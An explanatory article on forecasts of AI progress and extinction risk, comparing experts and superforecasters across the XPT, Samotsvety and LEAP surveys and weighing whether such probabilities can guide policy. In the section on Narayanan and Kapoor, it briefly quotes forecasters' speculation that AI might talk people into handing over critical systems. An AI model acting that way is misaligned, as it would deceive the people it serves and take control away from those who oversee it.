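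| Group | Event | Assumption | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | Extinction by 2200 | AGI by 2070 | 3% |
| XPT AI experts | Extinction by 2200 | AGI by 2070 | 7% |
| Good Judgment superforecasters | Extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's potential by 2200, through loss of control of AGI | AGI by 2070 | 6% |
| Machine-learning researchers | Extremely bad long-run outcome | Human-level machine intelligence | 5% |
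| Samotsvety | Existential catastrophe from AI | AGI by 2070 | 38% |

Samotsvety's odds are about 20 times those of the XPT superforecasters. This is the largest gap in the table, and both groups have strong forecasting records. Some of the gap comes from the wording, because Samotsvety's question also covered catastrophes that leave survivors. The Good Judgment question covered these too, but only if they were caused by loss of control, and Samotsvety's odds are still nearly ten times those of the Good Judgment superforecasters.

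Most of Samotsvety's members had at least read Carlsmith's report, and the team discussed it section by section in weekly meetings. But exposure to the argument can't fully explain their high estimates, since the Good Judgment superforecasters reviewed the same report and settled on 1%. Samotsvety also found some of its members through social connections, which tilted the team towards effective altruism. The five members from outside the movement thought AGI by 2100 slightly more likely than the whole team did, but gave lower estimates of the danger. Their estimate for existential catastrophe was 23%, still far above the superforecasters' 1%.

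## How much do forecasters disagree about technological progress?

In 2022, experts and superforecasters disagreed about the near future of AI slightly more than they did about the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, but less than they did about the chance of extinction. By spring 2026, their median forecasts of when AI will outperform human professionals were only three years apart. They seem to have converged much less on what such AI would do to the world.

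### The XPT's technology questions

The XPT included questions on AI, energy and other technologies, and 38 of its shorter-run questions had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the forecasts with what happened. Three of the AI questions were about the best AI scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level; and QuALITY, a test of comprehension of long texts. The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

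Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions. On average, the experts had given the actual outcomes a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters 9.7%. The Olympiad result surprised people most, since the experts had given it 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

Some of the gap on MATH came from news that hadn't reached everyone. At the end of June 2022, Google announced Minerva, a model that raised the best score from about 7% to 50%. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that in the tournament's first stage the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%. He suggests that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva in time. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts, but not to the experts' final median of about 80%. One participant withdrew from the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's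 score months before the public did.

As with AI, the experts expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, but this time the experts were less accurate. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, the experts expected 600,000 tonnes a year by 2024 and the superforecasters expected 320,000. The actual figure was 10,000.

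### Technology and extinction on one scale

Odds ratios put the AI forecasts on the same scale as the forecasts of catastrophe and extinction. In the table, "experts" means AI specialists, except in the two rows on all causes, which include every kind of expert. The test and Olympiad rows give the probabilities that forecasters assigned to what actually happened. "General AI" refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirming that artificial general intelligence exists.

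| Question | Experts (%) | Superforecasters (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 20 | 9.05 | 2.5 |
| MATH score | 21.4 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5 | 20.1 | 3.1 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| MMLU score | 25 | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6 | 1 | 6.3 |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3 | 0.38 | 8.1 |
| General AI by 2030 | 9 | 1 | 9.8 |

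The groups disagreed about general AI by 2030, a purely technological question, at least as much as they did about extinction. But the experts' 9% is the median of only five people. Among experts of all kinds, 12 to 15 of whom answered, the median was 3% (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Using that median lowers the odds ratio to 3.1, about the same as for the test scores.

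Another XPT question shows how unreliable such small groups can be. Participants estimated the chance that world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100. The median was 25% among five AI experts and 2.75% among the superforecasters, an odds ratio of nearly 12. When FRI repeated the question in a survey after the tournament, the median was 5% among 23 AI experts and 3% among the superforecasters, an odds ratio of 1.7. The later survey had no team discussion or rewards for accuracy, which may also have affected the answers.

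The test rows have a different weakness, because they compare the groups at only one point in their forecasts. AI did better than most people expected, so the outcomes fell in a range that the experts had thought more likely than the superforecasters had. If progress had stalled in 2022, the superforecasters would probably have given the actual scores a higher probability than the experts did, and the odds ratios would have been below 1. The outcomes were also towards the upper end of both groups' forecasts, where odds ratios tend to be large, as they are for very high economic growth.

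The dates also differ, which matters most for the comparison with extinction forecasts. The next table gives the odds ratios between AI experts and superforecasters for the same three dates.

| Question | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | 9.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 35 | 7.2 | 6.3 |
| Extinction from AI | 200 | 37 | 8.1 |

At every date, the groups disagreed more about whether AI would have caused extinction than about whether general AI would exist. This fits the earlier explanation that they disagree about both when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. General AI looks as divisive as extinction in the first table only because the table compares general AI by 2030 with extinction by 2100.

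### When did they expect advanced AI?

XPT participants also forecast the year in which a single AI system would meet four criteria. The system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against skilled questioners, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. According to Hadshar, the AI experts' median was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060.

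This 14-year gap is small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. The experts' median 90% range ran from 2029 to 2100, and the superforecasters' ran from 2035 to 2120. Each range spans at least 70 years, and the two overlap for 65 years. A superforecaster could therefore have considered the experts' median date plausible.

The two groups' forecasts of what drives AI progress were also fairly close. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* uses their answers in a model by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. The model's median date for transformative AI is 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2036 with Epoch's own. On growth in AI training spending, the two groups were much closer to each other than to Epoch. The superforecasters expected about 6% to 11% a year and the experts 6% to 20%, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91%.

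Other forecasters with strong records expected AGI far sooner than the XPT's superforecasters did. In January 2023, the Samotsvety team gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, while the superforecasters had given a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm its existence by then. The odds differ by a factor of about 44, more than four times the factor separating the superforecasters from the five AI experts. However, Samotsvety defined AGI differently, as a system that could pass a demanding Turing test by imitating a highly capable person who had access to experts. Its members had also seen ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the XPT closed.

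AGI forecasts can depend as much on the definition as on the date. During the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In the survey afterwards, they gave only a 13% chance that AI would fully replace human labour, or transform the world as profoundly, by 2070. Comparing forecasts that use different definitions of AGI is therefore a poor way to tell whether people have changed their minds.

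### A larger panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader and more recent comparison. It describes the panel's first three monthly surveys, which FRI began in June 2025. The panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

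People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the experts FRI invited but 28% of those who responded. The researchers gave their answers less weight to correct for this, which hardly changed the overall results.

Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts overall, but the two groups mostly agreed. Differences among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant. A later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, found similar agreement about the resources going into AI. The experts' median forecast for the capacity of the world's largest data centres in 2030 was 92 gigawatts, and the superforecasters' was 86.

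Individual experts disagreed far more than these medians suggest. Murphy and colleagues split the variance of the experts' forecasts in the way described earlier for GDP growth. Across all questions on which people could give a range, disagreement between forecasters made up 51% of the total variance, and each forecaster's own uncertainty made up the other 49%. In the growth study, disagreement made up less than a fifth. By this measure, experts disagree about technology nearly three times as much as economists do about growth. The comparison is approximate, because both studies fitted a full distribution to the few numbers each person gave, and LEAP's figure combines many different questions.

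In a typical example, the median expert forecast that Americans would use generative AI in 18% of their working hours in 2030, while a quarter said 9% or less and another quarter said 30% or more. Disagreement between experts made up 35% of the variance for 2025 and 47% for 2030. The experts disagreed even more about AI's role in medicine. A quarter thought that drugs discovered with AI would bring in at least half the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter thought the share would be less than 10%.

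LEAP also asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven famous problems when LEAP asked. The median expert said 60%, a quarter said less than 30%, and a quarter said more than 81%. The difference between the quartiles was 51 percentage points, an odds ratio of about 10. In the 2024 nuclear study, the odds ratio between the experts' quartiles was 22 for nuclear catastrophe and 7 for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

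Disagreement about the Millennium Prize looks far larger than disagreement about AI extinction when measured as a share of the total variance. The share is 26% for two equal-sized groups at 30% and 81%, compared with 1% for two at the XPT medians for AI extinction. The odds differ by almost as much between the AI extinction groups, but small probabilities keep their share low.

### What the 23% figure means

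LEAP asked experts what percentage of its panellists would, in December 2030, choose the "rapid" AI progress scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, and this misleading version spread widely. FRI corrected the wording after readers pointed out the problem.

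The 23% for the rapid scenario is a predicted share of votes, not a probability, so it can't be compared directly with the XPT's probabilities for general AI. Someone who is sure that exactly 23 out of every 100 panellists will choose the rapid scenario would answer 23%, even if they see almost no chance that it will be the most popular choice. Someone who sees a 23% chance that every panellist will choose it and a 77% chance that none will would also answer 23%.

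### Forecasts of general AI in 2026

LEAP asked directly about AGI in its eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

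These years are easy to misread because they are conditional on AGI arriving this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it will and, if it does, a 50% chance that it will arrive by 2050 and a 75% chance that it will arrive by 2065. Multiplying these gives overall chances of 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which imply that AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s. This is approximate, since the medians for the two questions may come from different people.

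In 2022, the XPT superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. LEAP's superforecasters now give about a 40% chance that their panel will recognise AGI by 2047. The experts' figure for 2050 fell slightly, from 46% in the XPT to about 40% in LEAP. The gap between the groups has almost closed, mainly because the superforecasters' forecasts rose.

The change in definition makes it hard to say how far the superforecasters have moved. Bostrom might recognise AGI before it could meet LEAP's standard for every occupation, so the comparison may understate the change. The survey after the XPT used a definition closer to LEAP's, based on human labour, and the superforecasters gave only 13% for 2070. Their LEAP forecast is three times as high, for a date 23 years earlier.

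Part of the convergence could also reflect a change in who was asked. The XPT figure came from five AI experts, while LEAP's panel is much larger and includes economists and policy specialists.

LEAP's repeated questions avoid this problem because the same people answer them. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups shrank by about half in nine months, again because the superforecasters moved further.

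On at least one measure, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, measures how long the software tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. The median superforecaster expects AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

### How the LEAP forecasts have fared

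So far, LEAP's forecasters have tended to underestimate AI on the hardest tests, as the XPT's forecasters did. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

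That score is weaker evidence than it looks. The test's problems change over time, and a commenter on the institute's report noted that GPT-5.2 had solved five of only 15. The leading earlier models had solved one problem each, but these were different problems, so together they had solved three.

The forecasts of METR's measure look more accurate, although they may still prove too low. In spring 2026, AI could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours, so most of the progress that both groups had expected for the rest of the year had already happened.

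Forecasters don't always underestimate AI, however. In a separate survey about 2025, the median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasts were also about right for a test of AI research skills and fairly close for computer use and software engineering. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

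The two groups can both be wrong even when they agree. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the experts' error of 19 percentage points was much larger than most of the gaps between the two groups' medians in LEAP.

### Agreeing on the technology but not on its effects

For a small study in 2025, METR and FRI recruited ten superforecasters and eight people with experience of AI research or of forecasting AI progress. They asked both groups about the pace of AI and its consequences, including how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029. This could happen if AI systems took over much of the research that improves them.

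The researchers measured progress in "effective compute", which accounts for both computing power and improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much power for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times faster if effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

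The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%, an odds ratio of 2.9. The researchers then asked participants to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, and the odds ratio fell to 1.2. The gap narrowed because the superforecasters raised their forecasts, and their doubts seem to have been mainly about whether AI would become that capable. Supposing that AI had succeeded at day-long research tasks made little difference, because many participants already expected this by 2027.

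The two groups still disagreed widely about how faster progress would affect society. The study asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of Covid and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%, so their odds differed by a factor of more than 40. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed that AI progress was three or even ten times faster, so the gap remained.

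The two groups' written explanations suggest why their forecasts differed. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to change energy use dramatically. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it meant AGI, and thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent the extreme events. With so few participants, one or two people could have shifted the medians considerably, and METR notes that individual answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. The experts were also unusual in that they all had some experience of forecasting AI.

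The XPT's follow-up survey gave a similar result with more people. Assuming AGI by 2070 reduced the ratio between the AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction by 2100 only from about nine to six (Hadshar). The groups were already fairly close on AGI itself, since the experts gave it a 20% chance by 2070 and the superforecasters 13%. Multiplying these chances by the extinction estimates that assume AGI (6% and 1%) gives 1.2% and 0.13%, which again differ by a factor of about nine.

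If forecasters' views on how dangerous AGI would be haven't changed, convergence on AGI dates should therefore reduce their disagreement about extinction by 2100 only modestly. It should also raise the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk, because doubling the chance of AGI by a given date roughly doubles the risk from AGI that arrives by then.

But those views may have changed too, perhaps because people now have years of experience with capable AI systems. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. The superforecasters also expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did. Their optimism doesn't show how likely they think extinction is, since someone can expect AI to be beneficial overall and still see a small chance of disaster.

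The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that LEAP's ninth survey later asked the panel about the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, both from any source and directly from AI. The XPT's definition uses the same 10% threshold, so these questions are a better test of whether the groups have converged on risk than their AGI forecasts are.

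## Does a good short-term record show whose long-run estimates to trust?

So far, a good short-term record doesn't show whose long-run estimates to trust. In the XPT, people who were more accurate about the near future did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk than those who were less accurate. There is little evidence on the accuracy of forecasts over several decades, and it mostly concerns events far more common than extinction.

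### Thirty-eight questions with answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had known answers. These questions covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) counts 172 questions in total, not the 59 that McCluskey remembered, presumably because it counts each deadline separately. In September 2025, FRI published the results in standard deviations, which compare a gap in accuracy with the usual spread of scores.

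Experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most accurate group of tournament participants was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Because the experts and superforecasters were so similar in accuracy, their records are no basis for choosing between the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for AI extinction and the AI experts' 3%.

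Individual participants did not beat two rules that require no judgement, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to beat about 84% of individuals if scores follow a bell curve. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

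A forecaster can score well on such questions without any insight into catastrophes. For example, a rule that always predicts no change gives extinction a probability of zero, and it would score perfectly in every year before an extinction.

### What can a null result rule out?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of several risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

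With 169 participants, chance alone would usually produce correlations between about -0.15 and 0.15, so FRI would probably have noticed a much stronger one. A correlation of 0.15 would hardly matter. The estimates of AI extinction risk have a standard deviation of about 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so accuracy scores would explain about 2% of the variance on that scale. Someone one standard deviation more accurate than average would, on average, give an estimate that was higher or lower by a factor of about 1.8, while the 5th and 95th percentiles differ by a factor of 390,000.

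Scores on 38 questions are a noisy measure of skill, however, and this noise weakens the observed correlation. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from skill and the rest from luck, a true correlation of 0.30 between skill and risk estimates would appear as 0.15. Skill could then account for up to 9% of the variance in risk estimates without FRI detecting it, which would still leave most of the disagreement unexplained by skill.

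A combined score may also hide opposite patterns on different subjects. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Someone who believes that only a record on AI bears on AI risk would leave out the climate questions. That would leave very few questions, and progress on the AI tests exceeded most people's expectations, so anyone who generally expects fast progress would have done well on them.

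Results from outside the tournament are no clearer. A commenter on FRI's announcement of the XPT results noted that Samotsvety, Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford had all stood out in the forecasting contests run by the blogger Scott Alexander, and that all three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter called this a tiny sample, confounded because many of these people belong to the same community.

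The questions that resolve in 2030 will test the same people over about eight years instead of two or three. FRI will be able to see whether those who did well by 2024 do well again, and whether accuracy over the longer period correlates with estimates of existential risk. Some of these questions could clearly favor one group's forecasts over the other's, but only if the less likely outcome occurs. For example, the AI experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the experts will have given the actual outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given it only 1.09 times the probability that the experts did. Other questions can't favor either group because their forecasts are about the same. Both groups expect about two international public health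 emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, for instance.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found little useful evidence in past forecasting exercises. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, the data needed to check others were hard to find, and forecasters rarely put a number on their confidence. One forecast from 1980 said that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 but gave no range, so nobody can say whether missing by 200 million would have been a failure.

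*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) had better data. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for the probabilities of political changes over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last of these periods had ended by 2022. Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 possible nuclear powers was to declare that it had nuclear weapons and prove it with a test. The 1997 group also estimated the probabilities of 40 possible secessions and border changes.

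The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. Over 25 years, change occurred in 12% of the nuclear cases and 23% of the border cases, so always answering "no" would have been right in most cases. The experts were people who had worked or written on the subject. The others were well-educated generalists who had not been selected for accuracy.

The table gives average Brier scores, which run from 0 to 1 in the version used here because it counts only the squared error for the event itself. The base-rate rule gives every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which change later occurred. The rule has an unfair advantage because nobody could have known that share in advance.

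| Subject and horizon | "No change" rule | Base-rate rule | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

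Long-range forecasting was therefore possible on both subjects, and expertise helped with nuclear weapons but not with borders. For countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years, the experts gave an average probability of 72% and the non-experts 52%. For those that didn't, the averages were 9% and 13%, so the experts did not simply give every country a higher probability. The experts were still more accurate when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb.

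The study offers some support for trusting people with a good early record. As the horizon lengthened, errors grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders, where the experts had no early lead, as on nuclear weapons. But this compares only two subjects, and the nuclear results depend on just three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea). The significance tests counted each country separately at each horizon, which overstates how much independent evidence there is. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they biased the test by asking easy questions in a calm period of history.

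Their probability scale is an even bigger obstacle to drawing conclusions about extinction. Participants could answer only in steps of 10% and were told to round down to zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. Someone who thought the chance was 4% would therefore have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.0001%. As a result of this rounding, 65% of all answers were zero.

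### One history

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which had not happened since 1945. On average, the nuclear experts gave 5% for the next 10 years and 11% for the next 25, while the non-experts gave 13% and 18%. No such attack had happened by 2022, so the experts scored better.

If nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the experts would have scored worse than the non-experts, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 over the two periods. The ranking on this question depended on a single event, and the fact that it didn't happen is weak evidence of how likely it was. With a 5% risk every year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear attack would still have been 28%. Tetlock and colleagues suggest using logarithmic scoring for such dangers, but its heavier penalties apply only if the disaster happens and someone survives to score the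 forecasts.

For longer periods the two groups nearly agreed, at about 30% for 50 years and 40% for a century. Trusting the experts because of their better record up to 2022 would therefore barely change the long-run forecast. But in the XPT, a large gap remained even for 2100.

### Scoring forecasts without an outcome

Researchers don't have to wait for an outcome to check whether a person's forecasts are consistent with each other. If an event has a constant and independent chance f in each of T periods, the chance that it happens at least once is

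1 − (1 − f)^T.

If the risk stays constant, a 20% chance in five years implies 36% in ten years and 67% in 25. In Tetlock's study, the long-range forecasts differed from such constant-risk figures by an average of 8 percentage points, and people who started at 10% or more mostly ended up below them. The nuclear experts came closest. Consistency may therefore be a sign of good judgement, but it can't show that someone started from the right number, and a constant risk is a poor assumption for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

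FRI used reciprocal scoring for the XPT's long-range questions, which means it scored forecasters against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. If a forecaster expects the others to study the evidence carefully and answer honestly, the best way to predict their answers is to study the same evidence and work out what it implies. If everyone reasons this way, honest effort earns the largest reward, even though nobody ever learns the outcome.

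Where researchers could check reciprocal scoring, in forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies, it did as well as ordinary scoring. But Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that it needs two assumptions: that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way to predict each other's answers. They doubt the first for AI extinction, because there is so little evidence to study. The second is weaker now that the XPT's results are available, because a forecaster who privately believes 5% can look up the superforecasters' median and answer 0.38%. If many people do this, forecasts in a later tournament could converge without anyone having learned anything about AI.

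Reciprocal scoring also measures each person's intersubjective accuracy, which is how well they predict other participants' forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, XPT participants with higher intersubjective accuracy gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. People who believe the risk is low take this as evidence for their view. Someone who understands what others think has probably listened to their arguments, and may be better informed in other ways too.

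But predicting opinion is a different skill from predicting events, and an accurate prediction of opinion is a poor guide to events when most people are wrong. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to the result AI achieved at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Anyone who had guessed that figure exactly would have had perfect intersubjective accuracy on the question, even though the figure was a poor forecast of the result.

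The link with low estimates could also arise without any difference in insight. People often assume that others think as they do, and when the true median is close to zero, measuring errors in percentage points favours those with low estimates. Suppose two participants each guess that the superforecasters' median for AI extinction, which was 0.38%, equals their own estimate, one of them 0.0001% and the other 10%. The first is wrong by about 0.4 percentage points and the second by 9.6. On a logarithmic scale, the second is more accurate, being too high by a factor of 26 while the first is too low by a factor of 3,800. FRI treats intersubjective accuracy as a possible early sign of reliability, which the questions for 2030 and 2050 can test.

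### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton think policymakers should ignore estimates of extinction risk from AI. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and they don't mind forecasting as an academic exercise. But they object to governments restricting people's freedom based on numbers that nobody can justify.

A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar cases in the past. Insurers estimate the risk of car accidents this way, and choosing a different set of past drivers might change their estimate by 20%. For AI extinction, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps us judge whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

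Forecasters can use a theory to estimate a risk when they have no past cases. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in modern times, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to large ones. No comparable theory connects AI research to extinction. Forecasters have compared the computing needs of AI with those of the human brain, but that comparison is about when powerful AI might arrive, not whether it would kill anyone.

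Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. A quarter of the XPT's AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three quarters of superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as that AI might talk people into handing over critical systems, or that it might leave Earth alone because space has more resources.

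A good short-term record would help if it showed skill at judging tiny probabilities, but a thought experiment with two forecasters suggests that it can't. The true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F always reports the true probability. Forecaster G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, and so overestimates very rare events, sometimes by orders of magnitude. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better under logarithmic scoring, or about a trillion under the Brier score.

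Those figures are so large mainly because F and G forecast different events, so one of them may get luckier questions. If they forecast the same events, their scores are identical for everything above 1%, and most of the luck cancels out. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule, and only the 1,000 or so about events rarer than 1% would make any difference. Overestimating rare events is therefore detectable in principle. But 1,000 such questions are far more than any tournament described so far has scored, and skill at judging rare storms or coups might not carry over to extinction. The 2024 paper *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* argues more broadly that tournament accuracy depends on clear-cut questions unlike most real-world problems.

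Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because of how forecasts are scored. Logarithmic scoring imposes an infinite penalty on someone who gives zero probability to an event that happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to lean towards the top of their range. Someone who thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally plausible should report the average, about 0.5%. The average is also the figure needed to calculate expected deaths, so this isn't necessarily a distortion. They add that if anyone's estimates deserve weight, superforecasters' do, because research shows that experts forecast worse. FRI's scoring of the XPT, published the following year, found no such difference.

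### The case for stating a number anyway

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, only in vaguer language. Narayanan and Kapoor write of policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible" and say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Hickman asks by how much. A reader commented on their essay that if the risk is too uncertain to justify restrictions, it is also too uncertain for anyone to be confident that restrictions would backfire. Hickman worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and previously for FRI, so she had a professional interest in forecasting, but this doesn't affect the argument.

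To show what numbers add, she gives the example of one person who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first thinks such an attack has a 1% chance and would raise their risk estimate to 1 in 1,000 if it happened. The second, who already thinks it 80% likely, would move only to 10.2%.

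The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if one happens, already make a total risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times the one in a million they started with. The mistake strengthens Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the person had said only that catastrophe was very unlikely but an attack would worry them.

People can also use numerical forecasts to follow how opinion changes. On Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspaper commentators contradicted each other about whether it would. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for using numbers to forecast wars, but a weaker one for extinction, where a rising number might reflect new evidence or only a change of mood.

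In a 2024 interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that officials discussing AI already assume the risk is large enough to matter, without saying how large. He thinks published estimates give them something to disagree with, even if the experts and superforecasters are both wrong. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes this approach, treating the XPT forecasts as the "gold standard" for its estimates of biological catastrophe while warning that they may not be correct. But Karger partly agrees with the critics. He sees less evidence so far that subjective forecasts are useful to decision-makers, who find it easier to rely on an analyst's account of how something might happen than on an unexplained number from a crowd.

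Explicit estimates can also show when a disagreement doesn't affect a decision. Suppose a safety rule would do as much harm as the loss of 100,000 lives but would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI. In a population of 8 billion, the rule would be worth adopting if that risk were above 0.0125%. The median superforecaster (0.38%) and the median AI expert (3%) are both above this threshold, so they could both support the rule even though their estimates differ by a factor of eight. Someone who put the risk at 0.0001% would oppose it.

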